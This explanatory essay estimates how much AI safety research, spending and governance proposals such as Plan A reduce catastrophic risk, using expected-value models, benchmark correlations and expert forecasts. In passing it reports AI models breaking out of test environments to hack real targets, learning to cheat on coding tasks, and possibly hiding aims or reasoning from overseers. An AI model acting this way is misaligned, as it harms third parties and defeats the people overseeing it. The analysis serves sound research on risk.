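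Let *B* be the reduction in risk when a project helps and *H* the increase when it does harm:

expected reduction = 0.036 × (0.7 × *B* − 0.3 × *H*)

By default, the harm was 30% as large as the benefit, so the expected reduction is 2.2% of *B*. If a successful project averted 50 microdooms, a project chosen at random would avert about 1.1 on average. The expected reduction falls to zero when the harm is 2.33 times the benefit (0.7 / 0.3), and above that the average project makes catastrophe more likely. The 96.4% chance of having no effect does not affect this threshold. A donor who is unsure whether a project is worth funding at all should therefore study how it could go wrong before refining the estimate of its chance of having an effect.

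Donors who especially want to avoid doing harm will reject projects more readily. For an alignment project costing at least $8 billion, the defaults gave a gain of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000 if the donor cared only about expected value. Under one of the more cautious weightings, the result was a loss of 56 years.

Effects this rare are also hard to simulate. When Rethink Priorities included a long future, the expected value kept switching between positive and negative even with 150,000 simulations, and it stabilized only after billions. A project that averts 10 microdooms changes the outcome in only one or two of 150,000 simulated futures, so a single simulated backfire can reverse the result.

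The defaults are little more than placeholders. Under them, the multibillion-dollar project had a lower chance of having any effect than the small one, and a team member agreed this was odd when a reader pointed it out. Another reader noticed that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects. The reply, below the Rethink Priorities announcement, was that users should put "very little trust" in the defaults because the team had been unable to agree on them. The group still describes the effect of interventions on extinction risk as an uncertain assumption in its 2026 model.

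The main argument that safety work has done harm is that it speeds up AI development. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. Critics think past safety research helped AI companies attract customers and investment, and so brought dangerous systems closer before anyone knew how to control them. Safety work could also give governments false confidence, or draw talented people into a field where some of them end up building more powerful models.

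Work that reduces risk but also speeds up AI development is harmful overall if the lost preparation time would have reduced risk by more than the work does. Suppose a new technique removes 0.5 percentage points of risk but makes powerful AI arrive six months earlier. If each extra year of preparation would have removed 0.4 points, losing six months adds back 0.2 points, so the technique still reduces risk by 0.3 points overall. It would increase risk overall if it made powerful AI arrive more than 15 months earlier.

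Defenders reply that companies want their products to follow instructions and would soon have developed these techniques anyway, so safety researchers did not speed up progress by much. This replaceability argument applies to the benefit as well. If a company would have invented the same technique a year later, the researchers brought forward both the extra safety and the extra sales by only a year. The case for safety research is stronger for work that few customers would pay for, such as tests for hidden goals, because companies are less likely to do it anyway and it does little to increase sales. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest support alignment work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse.

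People who want to reduce the risk also disagree about whether careful companies should build advanced AI at all. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four helpful interventions, but acknowledges that many of its readers assume such projects do more harm than good. For interventions like this, the disagreement over whether they raise or lower the risk matters more than a more precise estimate of how much they change it.

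### How much should a country spend?

Economists can also ask how much a given reduction in risk is worth. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

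At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones gets this result without giving any value to future generations. He compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

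The value of avoiding a risk does not tell a government how much to spend, because that also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones's assumption about this amounts to:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^*y*

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *y* is total spending measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 50%, so spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones has no data on φ or ξ, so he tries a wide range of values for each.

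If the danger is ten years away, optimal spending in Jones's baseline model is 15.8% of GDP every year until then. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was low and the spending ineffective. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

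The baseline recommendation looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. This is probably because the equations compare the benefit of ten years of spending with only one year's worth of lost consumption. The next table shows how the recommended annual spending changes with effectiveness when the other inputs stay at their baseline values. The last column accounts for the cost of all ten years.

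| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | Jones's equation | With all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0 |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 90% | 10.5% of GDP | 1.4% of GDP |
| 99% | 6.9% of GDP | 2.2% of GDP |

In Jones's equation, the recommended spending rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective, because barely effective spending isn't worthwhile and very effective spending achieves its goal with little money. His baseline is close to the peak. With the full cost included, the recommended spending at the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well.

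In the corrected model, optimal spending is still about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, the median in Grace's survey of AI researchers. The baseline assumption about the effect of spending is also very pessimistic. Jones assumes that $30 trillion, about one year of US GDP, would avert only 2,500 microdooms, at $12 billion each. By contrast, if a safety researcher cost $10 million over a career and averted the 49.6 microdooms in the 2023 model, each microdoom averted would cost about $200,000. The two models' figures for how much risk a dollar averts differ by a factor of about 60,000, and neither figure is supported by evidence.

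In slides from August 2025, Jones made a more modest proposal, calling it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, averting one microdoom is worth $3.4 billion, so the spending is justified if it averts at least 30 microdooms. His baseline implies that it would avert only about 12. If averting a microdoom cost as little as the researcher model estimates, the benefits would be many thousands of times the spending, though diminishing returns would set in long before anyone had spent that much.

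### Ranking without knowing the total risk

Some comparisons do not require the size of the risk. Suppose one safeguard removes 10% of a risk and another removes 5% of the same risk. If the risk is *R*, their effects are 0.10 × *R* and 0.05 × *R*, so the first removes twice as much whether *R* is 0.1% or 50%. If the first costs $30 million and the second $10 million, the second is the better buy, again for any value of *R*:

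10% / $30 million ≈ 0.33% per $1 million

5% / $10 million = 0.5% per $1 million

A sceptic and a pessimist can agree on how to rank safeguards if they agree on the proportion by which each one cuts the risk. They also need to agree on the ratio between the risks if the safeguards act on different ones. For example, cutting the risk of losing control of AI by 5% reduces the overall risk more than cutting the risk of deliberate misuse by 10% if loss of control is more than twice as likely as misuse.

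The proportions also have to stay the same whether the risk is high or low. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 30% risk. One technique removes half the risk if alignment is easy and none if it is hard. Another removes 10% in either case. The first has the higher average proportion, 25% against 10%, but the second removes more risk:

First technique: 0.5 × (50% × 2%) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 percentage points

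Second technique: 0.5 × (10% × 2%) + 0.5 × (10% × 30%) = 1.6 percentage points

A safety measure that works only when there was little danger anyway can look very good if analysts average its percentage effects.

Comparing AI safety with other causes does require knowing the size of the risk. Suppose a $10 million grant removes 0.001% of the risk of human extinction. If the risk is 10%, the grant averts one microdoom and in expectation saves about 8,200 people now alive, at about $1,200 each. If the risk is 0.1%, it saves 82, at about $122,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. If they save a life for $5,000, the AI grant saves more lives per dollar only if the risk is above about 2.4%, which is true under the AI experts' estimate of 3% but not the superforecasters' 0.38%.

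If future generations count too, the effect of the total risk is less obvious. In the simplest model that Muñoz Morán considers, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then about *v* / *r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching that future by *f* × *r*:

*f* × *r* × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

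If the risk is the same in every century, its level cancels out when calculating the intervention's value. Someone who thinks the risk is high should value the intervention no more than someone who thinks it is low, because humanity would probably not last long after being saved. The intervention is worth much more if this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are safe, since surviving it would then lead to a much longer future. Anyone using this argument to rank AI safety above other causes therefore also needs to estimate later risks.

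A comparison between causes can be badly wrong if one of its inputs is wrong. In 2026 a university student published a calculator that compared a career in AI safety with donations to GiveWell's charities. Its default probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.75%, which the student attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student could not say where 0.75% had come from. The calculator's estimate of a career's value is proportional to the risk, so correcting the input would multiply that estimate by about 33. The mistake was easy to miss because 0.75% lies between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'.

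## Why are technical problems easier to assess than governance proposals?

A project's leverage depends on how much of the risk it removes. Researchers can measure something related to that for some technical work. They usually have nothing to measure for a proposed law or treaty until governments adopt it, and even then they can observe only some of its effects.

A problem is well-defined if it meets four criteria:

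1. The goal is precise enough for people to agree on whether someone has reached it.
2. Other people can run a test of any proposed solution.
3. Results arrive soon enough to correct mistakes.
4. The result does not depend on who runs the test.

### A technical problem and a proposed law

One technical problem is how to keep an AI agent within the limits of its task. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise the same year, Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

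One governance proposal is to limit how much computing power AI companies may use for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, suggests this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks the leading companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, and he would cap that share at 20%, leaving the rest for serving customers.

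| Criterion | Keeping an agent within its task | Capping research at 20% of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Precise goal | The agent affects nothing outside the exercise | The cap is precise, but its purpose, a lower risk of catastrophe, has no agreed measure |
| Test that others can run | Repeat the exercise and count the violations | Inspectors can check compliance, but nobody can test the effect on risk |
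| Timely feedback | Soon after each run | Within months for compliance, perhaps never for risk |
| Same result whoever runs it | Roughly, with the same model and exercise | Yes for compliance, but views on risk depend on the assessor |

Suppose a developer claims to have fixed the agent. If the fix did nothing and the runs are independent, each run still has a 34 in 43 chance of being clean. The chance of 13 clean runs in a row is then:

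(34/43)¹³ ≈ 4.7%

So 13 runs would probably be enough to expose a useless fix. No similar test exists for the cap. Kokotajlo guesses that it would slow AI progress by 25% or perhaps 50%, but if the US government adopted it, no one could observe how fast AI would have progressed without it.

### What a solved problem leaves open

Suppose a new training method cuts the agent's violations by 90%. How much that reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on three things the test does not measure.

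The method may not address the dangerous case, in which an agent hides its aims until nobody can stop it instead of overstepping its task in plain sight. Kokotajlo worries most about hidden failures, which "only become apparent and obvious after it's too late". Developers get no early feedback on these failures, so the problem no longer meets the third criterion.

The method may also fail on stronger systems. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which makes it harder for them to develop complicated plans unnoticed. Later models may reason in a form that people cannot read. Kokotajlo imagines such a design being five times more efficient, in which case a developer would have to give up that gain to keep the readable reasoning and any safety method that relied on it.

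Finally, companies may not adopt the method. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies commonly train their models on some coding tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, which probably teaches it to cheat. The companies look for these tasks and remove some of them, but he says competition keeps this from being their highest priority.

We can put made-up numbers on these gaps. Say half of the improvement carries over to the dangerous case, there is a 30% chance that the method works on the systems that could cause a catastrophe, and developers of 60% of those systems adopt it. The share of this kind of risk that it removes is:

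90% × 50% × 30% × 60% ≈ 8%

Only the 90% came from a test. The other numbers are guesses, two of them about the future, like an estimate of what a treaty would achieve.

Whole safety plans have the same weakness. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Backups improve the odds by giving a condition more than one way to hold. For example, one of Google's conditions holds if developers can align the AI that helps build later systems, or if misalignment turns out to be easy to spot.

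### Safety scores that rise anyway

A test can meet all four criteria and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. This accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capability score.

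They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
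| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, a combination that explains 71% of the variation in a set of benchmarks correlates at about 0.84 (√0.71) with a typical one of them. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behaved almost exactly like ordinary capability tests. A company could expect a better score on both by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

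This matters for leverage because a rise that would have happened anyway is not evidence that safety work achieved anything. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

A model's calibration score can depend heavily on the formula used. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration across language models and found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better a guide to when it is wrong. This makes the score misleading for comparing models, though it is sound for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

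A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important. More capable models may really make fewer harmful mistakes, in which case that part of the problem needs less special effort. A benchmark can also have a low correlation with capability because it measures something that has nothing to do with catastrophe, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that the benchmark is good.

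Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Their results supported testing behaviour rather than knowledge, since sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. But behavioural tests also have weaknesses, because many use artificial settings and recent models often identify them as possible tests.

### From a proposal to a lower risk

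A governance proposal reduces risk only if a government enacts it, companies comply, and compliance changes how they develop AI. That change must also lower the risk by more than any side effects raise it.

For Kokotajlo's cap, only the early steps in this chain can be measured. He expects compliance to be easy to check, because inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing, though companies might try to relabel research as customer service. If the cap slowed progress by 25%, two years' worth of progress would take two years and eight months. If it slowed progress by 50%, the same progress would take four years. If each extra year of preparation removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, the figure assumed earlier for a technique that speeds up AI, the cap would remove between 0.27 and 0.8 points.

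The main side effect is that companies might move their research abroad or Chinese developers might catch up. Kokotajlo expects Chinese developers to gain only a little, because he thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American work, so slowing the United States would also slow China. If he is wrong and these effects cancel half of the benefit, the cap removes between 0.13 and 0.4 points. If they outweigh the benefit, the cap makes catastrophe more likely.

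These figures still assume the law is enacted. An advocate who raised its chance of enactment by five percentage points would produce only 5% of the benefit in expectation, or about 70 to 200 microdooms averted if displacement cancels half. She could not find out afterwards whether she had raised the chance by five points or not at all.

Governance can also make technical work more effective. If a law required every developer to use the training method described above, adoption would rise from 60% to 100%, and the share of risk removed would rise from 8% to 13.5%. Someone who assesses the method and the law separately has to decide which to credit for the difference.

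### The case of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a much longer chain. The project calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction, though it considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

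Each country would declare its AI chips and let the other inspect the data centres that hold them. Companies would publish their research and training methods, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and other developers could catch up. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's new data centres, for example through chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code. If the deal collapsed, neither could then race ahead with computing power built while it was in force.

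In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep these systems under heavy guard, and use them to work out how to align stronger ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the pause can't last indefinitely. The planners estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Agreements also break down. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

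The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if it does. Let us treat that as existential catastrophe and assume that the risk without Plan A is 50%. If *p* is the chance of Plan A:

total risk = *p* × 15% + (1 − *p*) × 50%

With *p* at 10%, the total is 46.5%. A campaign that raised *p* to 11% would lower the total to 46.15%, a reduction of 0.35 percentage points, or 3,500 microdooms. A one-point increase would give the same reduction if *p* started at 5% or 20%, but the size of the reduction depends on the assumed 50% risk without Plan A. If that risk were 20%, the same campaign would lower the total by only 0.05 points.

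Nobody knows how much a campaign would change *p*, so the next table shows what a $10 million campaign would achieve under different guesses.

| Change in the chance of Plan A | Microdooms averted | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| +1 percentage point | 3,500 | $2,900 |
| +0.01 points | 35 | $290,000 |
| +0.0001 points | 0.35 | $29 million |
| −0.01 points | −35 | The campaign adds risk |

The model of safety researchers in the previous section implied a cost of about $200,000 per microdoom, also without evidence. To match that, the campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A by one in 7,000. No study or track record shows whether spending $10 million would raise it by more or less than that, or cause a backlash.

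The available evidence consists of impressions, which cannot be turned into a value for the table. Kokotajlo says he has asked many people what will be politically feasible and that nobody really knows. He thinks specialists in Washington understand what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible once AI has transformed things. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale", and Kokotajlo replied that the goal had been careful analysis rather than persuasion. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the plan was too strange to persuade politicians.

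The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But they cannot confirm the 15%, because the person playing the AI systems often decides whether those systems are aligned. The games are more informative about how governments might behave. In roughly two of them, the countries restricted computing power without requiring openness about research, made little progress on alignment, and lost control of AI after a new administration lifted the limits.

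### Risk at different levels of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the chance of an AI takeover under five levels of political will. He also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. His own Plan A involves strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company spends its two-to-nine-month lead on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does the work with limited computing power, and in Plan E, almost nobody tries to reduce the risk. He put the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

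That difference of 68 percentage points does not measure how much a treaty would reduce the risk. A world with enough political will for Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and better-funded regulators, which would lower the risk even if the treaty failed.

Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. That can make sense because improving a plan helps only if people end up following it. For example, removing two percentage points of risk from a plan with a 40% chance of happening lowers the total risk by 0.8 points, while removing five points from a plan with a 5% chance lowers it by 0.25.

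His 7% for Plan A is about half of Kokotajlo's 15%, even though they wrote *AI 2040* together. Part of the gap may come from estimating different outcomes, since a total catastrophe could happen without an AI takeover. Other critics disagree by much more. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects objections to the scenario, several of which also apply to Greenblatt's estimates.

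Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He values the plan mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. If he is right, 7% is far too low for Plan A. The journalist Timothy Lee rejects the idea that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. His view would make 75% far too high for Plan E. More precise estimates of political will would not settle either objection.

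The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He later decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. Even the best plan may have a small chance of success. Richard Ngo, who gave feedback on drafts, objects that readers can't easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they merely expect. Anyone estimating the probability of each event needs to know this.

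One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that controls on large data centres could stop being enough to prevent superintelligence if researchers remain free to publish, because somebody may discover how to build it on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Evidence could help answer this technical question, because researchers can measure how much a new method's advantage depends on scale.

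### Where the contrast breaks down

Some governance questions are as well-defined as a laboratory test. For example, inspectors from either side should reach the same answer about whether a country's chips are where it says they are. Kokotajlo points out that inspectors could start today by visiting data centres and confirming that the machines are switched off. To check machines that are running, they would need monitoring devices, which Alexander expects to take one or two years to develop. A government could test its inspectors by having one team hide chips and another look for them. It is even easier to check whether a company has published a document that the law requires.

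Some technical aims, however, are vague. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system is aligned. The benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined measure alignment by whether people prefer a system's answers, and people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. Even a system that passed every test of honesty might behave differently in an untested situation. It is also unclear what a system should be aligned with. Alexander lists government orders, the general will of humanity and moral truths that the AI works out for itself as possibilities, and no experiment can show which is right.

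Questions are easier to assess when they have quick, repeatable answers. Technical research has more of these questions than governance does because researchers can often rerun an experiment, but they can't rerun a country's history. For both a training method and a treaty, though, it takes judgement to infer that a measured change lowers the risk of catastrophe.

A problem's importance doesn't depend on how easy it is to measure. Suppose a funder can pay for a project that will almost certainly avert 10 microdooms, or for one that has a 1% chance of averting 3,500 and otherwise does nothing. The second averts 35 on average, but a funder who supports only work with visible results will never choose it. Still, a proposal isn't valuable just because nobody can measure it, and its supporters can always pick a probability that makes it look better than the alternative. If the 1% were really 0.1%,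 the second project would avert only 3.5 microdooms on average.

### Why work on speculative proposals at all?

The best argument for preparing governance proposals early is that a crisis can suddenly make them politically possible. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Kokotajlo gives the example of the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was unthinkable until Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In a number of his group's war games, governments suddenly agreed to shut down AI development, usually too late to help. These examples show that political limits can change quickly, but not how often having a plan ready affects the outcome, since people remember the plans that were adopted in a crisis and forget the rest.

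A detailed proposal also gives critics something specific to correct, such as the order of its steps, which a vaguer call for international cooperation would not include. After hearing objections, Kokotajlo decided that Plan A should have started with American regulation and then moved to a deal with China. He now thinks this order is more plausible and a better strategy, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made sacrifices itself.

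Parts of a proposal can be useful even if the full proposal is never adopted. Greenblatt, quoted by thezvi, considers Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because verification and openness about research would help a lot by themselves. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers can build and test prototypes now, without knowing how likely a treaty is.

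If governments wanted a deal before that equipment existed, they could switch off their AI chips and inspect them by hand. Kokotajlo thinks an emergency programme to build monitored data centres would take six to eighteen months, during which the idle chips would earn nothing. If the equipment were already available, existing data centres could keep serving customers while inspectors checked that nobody was using them for large training runs, so a government would lose much less by agreeing.

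## Can conditional forecasts show how much a policy would reduce the risk?

A forecaster can estimate the overall risk with a policy and without it, rather than tracing every step from the law to its effects. Each estimate is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else happens. Subtracting the risk with the policy from the risk without it gives the policy's leverage, provided that the policy and its effects are the only differences between the two futures the forecaster has in mind. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are also conditional, but on the pace of progress rather than on a policy.

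### 272 experts, with and without mitigations

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied this approach to 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things that are harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

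On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
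| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe AI into use | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

The organisers left the mitigations vague because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. One expert may have imagined a licensing law and another voluntary testing, so we can't attribute the drop from 21.5% to 12% to either policy. The organisers also did not ask which measures would work or how much they would cost.

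They point out that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. That can't fully explain the differences, since concentration of power started slightly higher than competition but fell less. Perhaps the experts think races between developers are easier to restrain, though the margins of error are wide and different sets of experts rated the two risks. The reductions can't be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two rows.

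The organisers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. They recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and these specialists may be more worried than other experts. The harm scale also groups outcomes that are hard to compare, counting both a million deaths and a permanent authoritarian regime as catastrophic, though the regime may be far worse.

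These estimates are much higher than LEAP's. The LEAP experts' forecasts implied about a 16% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The gap may be partly because the Delphi study used averages rather than medians and included harms such as lost privacy. If the Delphi estimates are several times too high, the absolute reductions are probably too high as well, though the relative reductions could still be about right.

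### Epidemics with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. They then revised that estimate for 13 scenarios about what large language models could do, and for some scenarios with specific safeguards.

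| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against "jailbreaking", meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The law would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the forecast risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4% a year, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* makes clear that the 1.5% in its abstract belongs to a different scenario from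 the 0.4%, so it isn't the starting point for this reduction.

This reduction applies only if AI has enabled half of non-experts to produce the virus. If there were a 20% chance of that, and the safeguards had no effect otherwise, they would reduce the risk by an expected 0.17 percentage points. The 0.4% also assumes the whole package of safeguards, so it does not show what the screening law would achieve by itself.

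One of the conditions was soon met. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the median expert's conditional forecast was right, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. However, when the institute later surveyed 77 other forecasters, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, who may have expected better safeguards, but people may also find a hypothetical test result more alarming than a real one.

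The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had language models from mid-2025.

| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
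|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and about four in the other. A trial this small could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, but would not easily have missed an effect as large as most respondents expected. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

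The trial tested what AI adds to the danger, but it didn't test safeguards. The same design could do so by giving one group models with safeguards and the other group models without them. That would measure the first step from a safeguard to a lower risk, though today's models are much more capable than those in the trial.

### When a helpful law looks harmful

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can be misleading about a policy's effect. Governments often act because they have seen signs of danger. In September 2026, after alarm over rogue AI incidents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A forecaster who learns that a government has passed a safety law therefore also learns something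 about the danger.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious warning signs appear | 20% | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| No serious warning signs | 80% | 10% | 3% | 2% |

The law removes a third of the risk in both situations. But it passes in 24% of possible futures, and two-thirds of those have warning signs. Only about 5% of the futures without the law have them. So the two conditional forecasts are:

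P(catastrophe, given the law) = 0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 2% ≈ 14%

P(catastrophe, given no law) = 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 4.4%

Subtracting them suggests that the law raises the risk by almost ten percentage points. To find its real effect, we have to compare a world where the law passes whatever happens with one where it never passes:

Always: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

Never: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

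The law lowers the risk by 2.8 percentage points. Better forecasting would not prevent the mistake, because 14% and 4.4% are the correct answers to the questions the forecaster was asked. Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A when we observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A when we make B happen. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that decision-makers need P(A | do(B)), but conditional forecasts give them P(A | B).

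A policy's effect can be hard to separate from what its adoption reveals about the people who chose it. In 2022, a betting market put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. A no-fly zone might well have led to a clash with Russia. But Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and such leaders might have escalated the war in other ways too.

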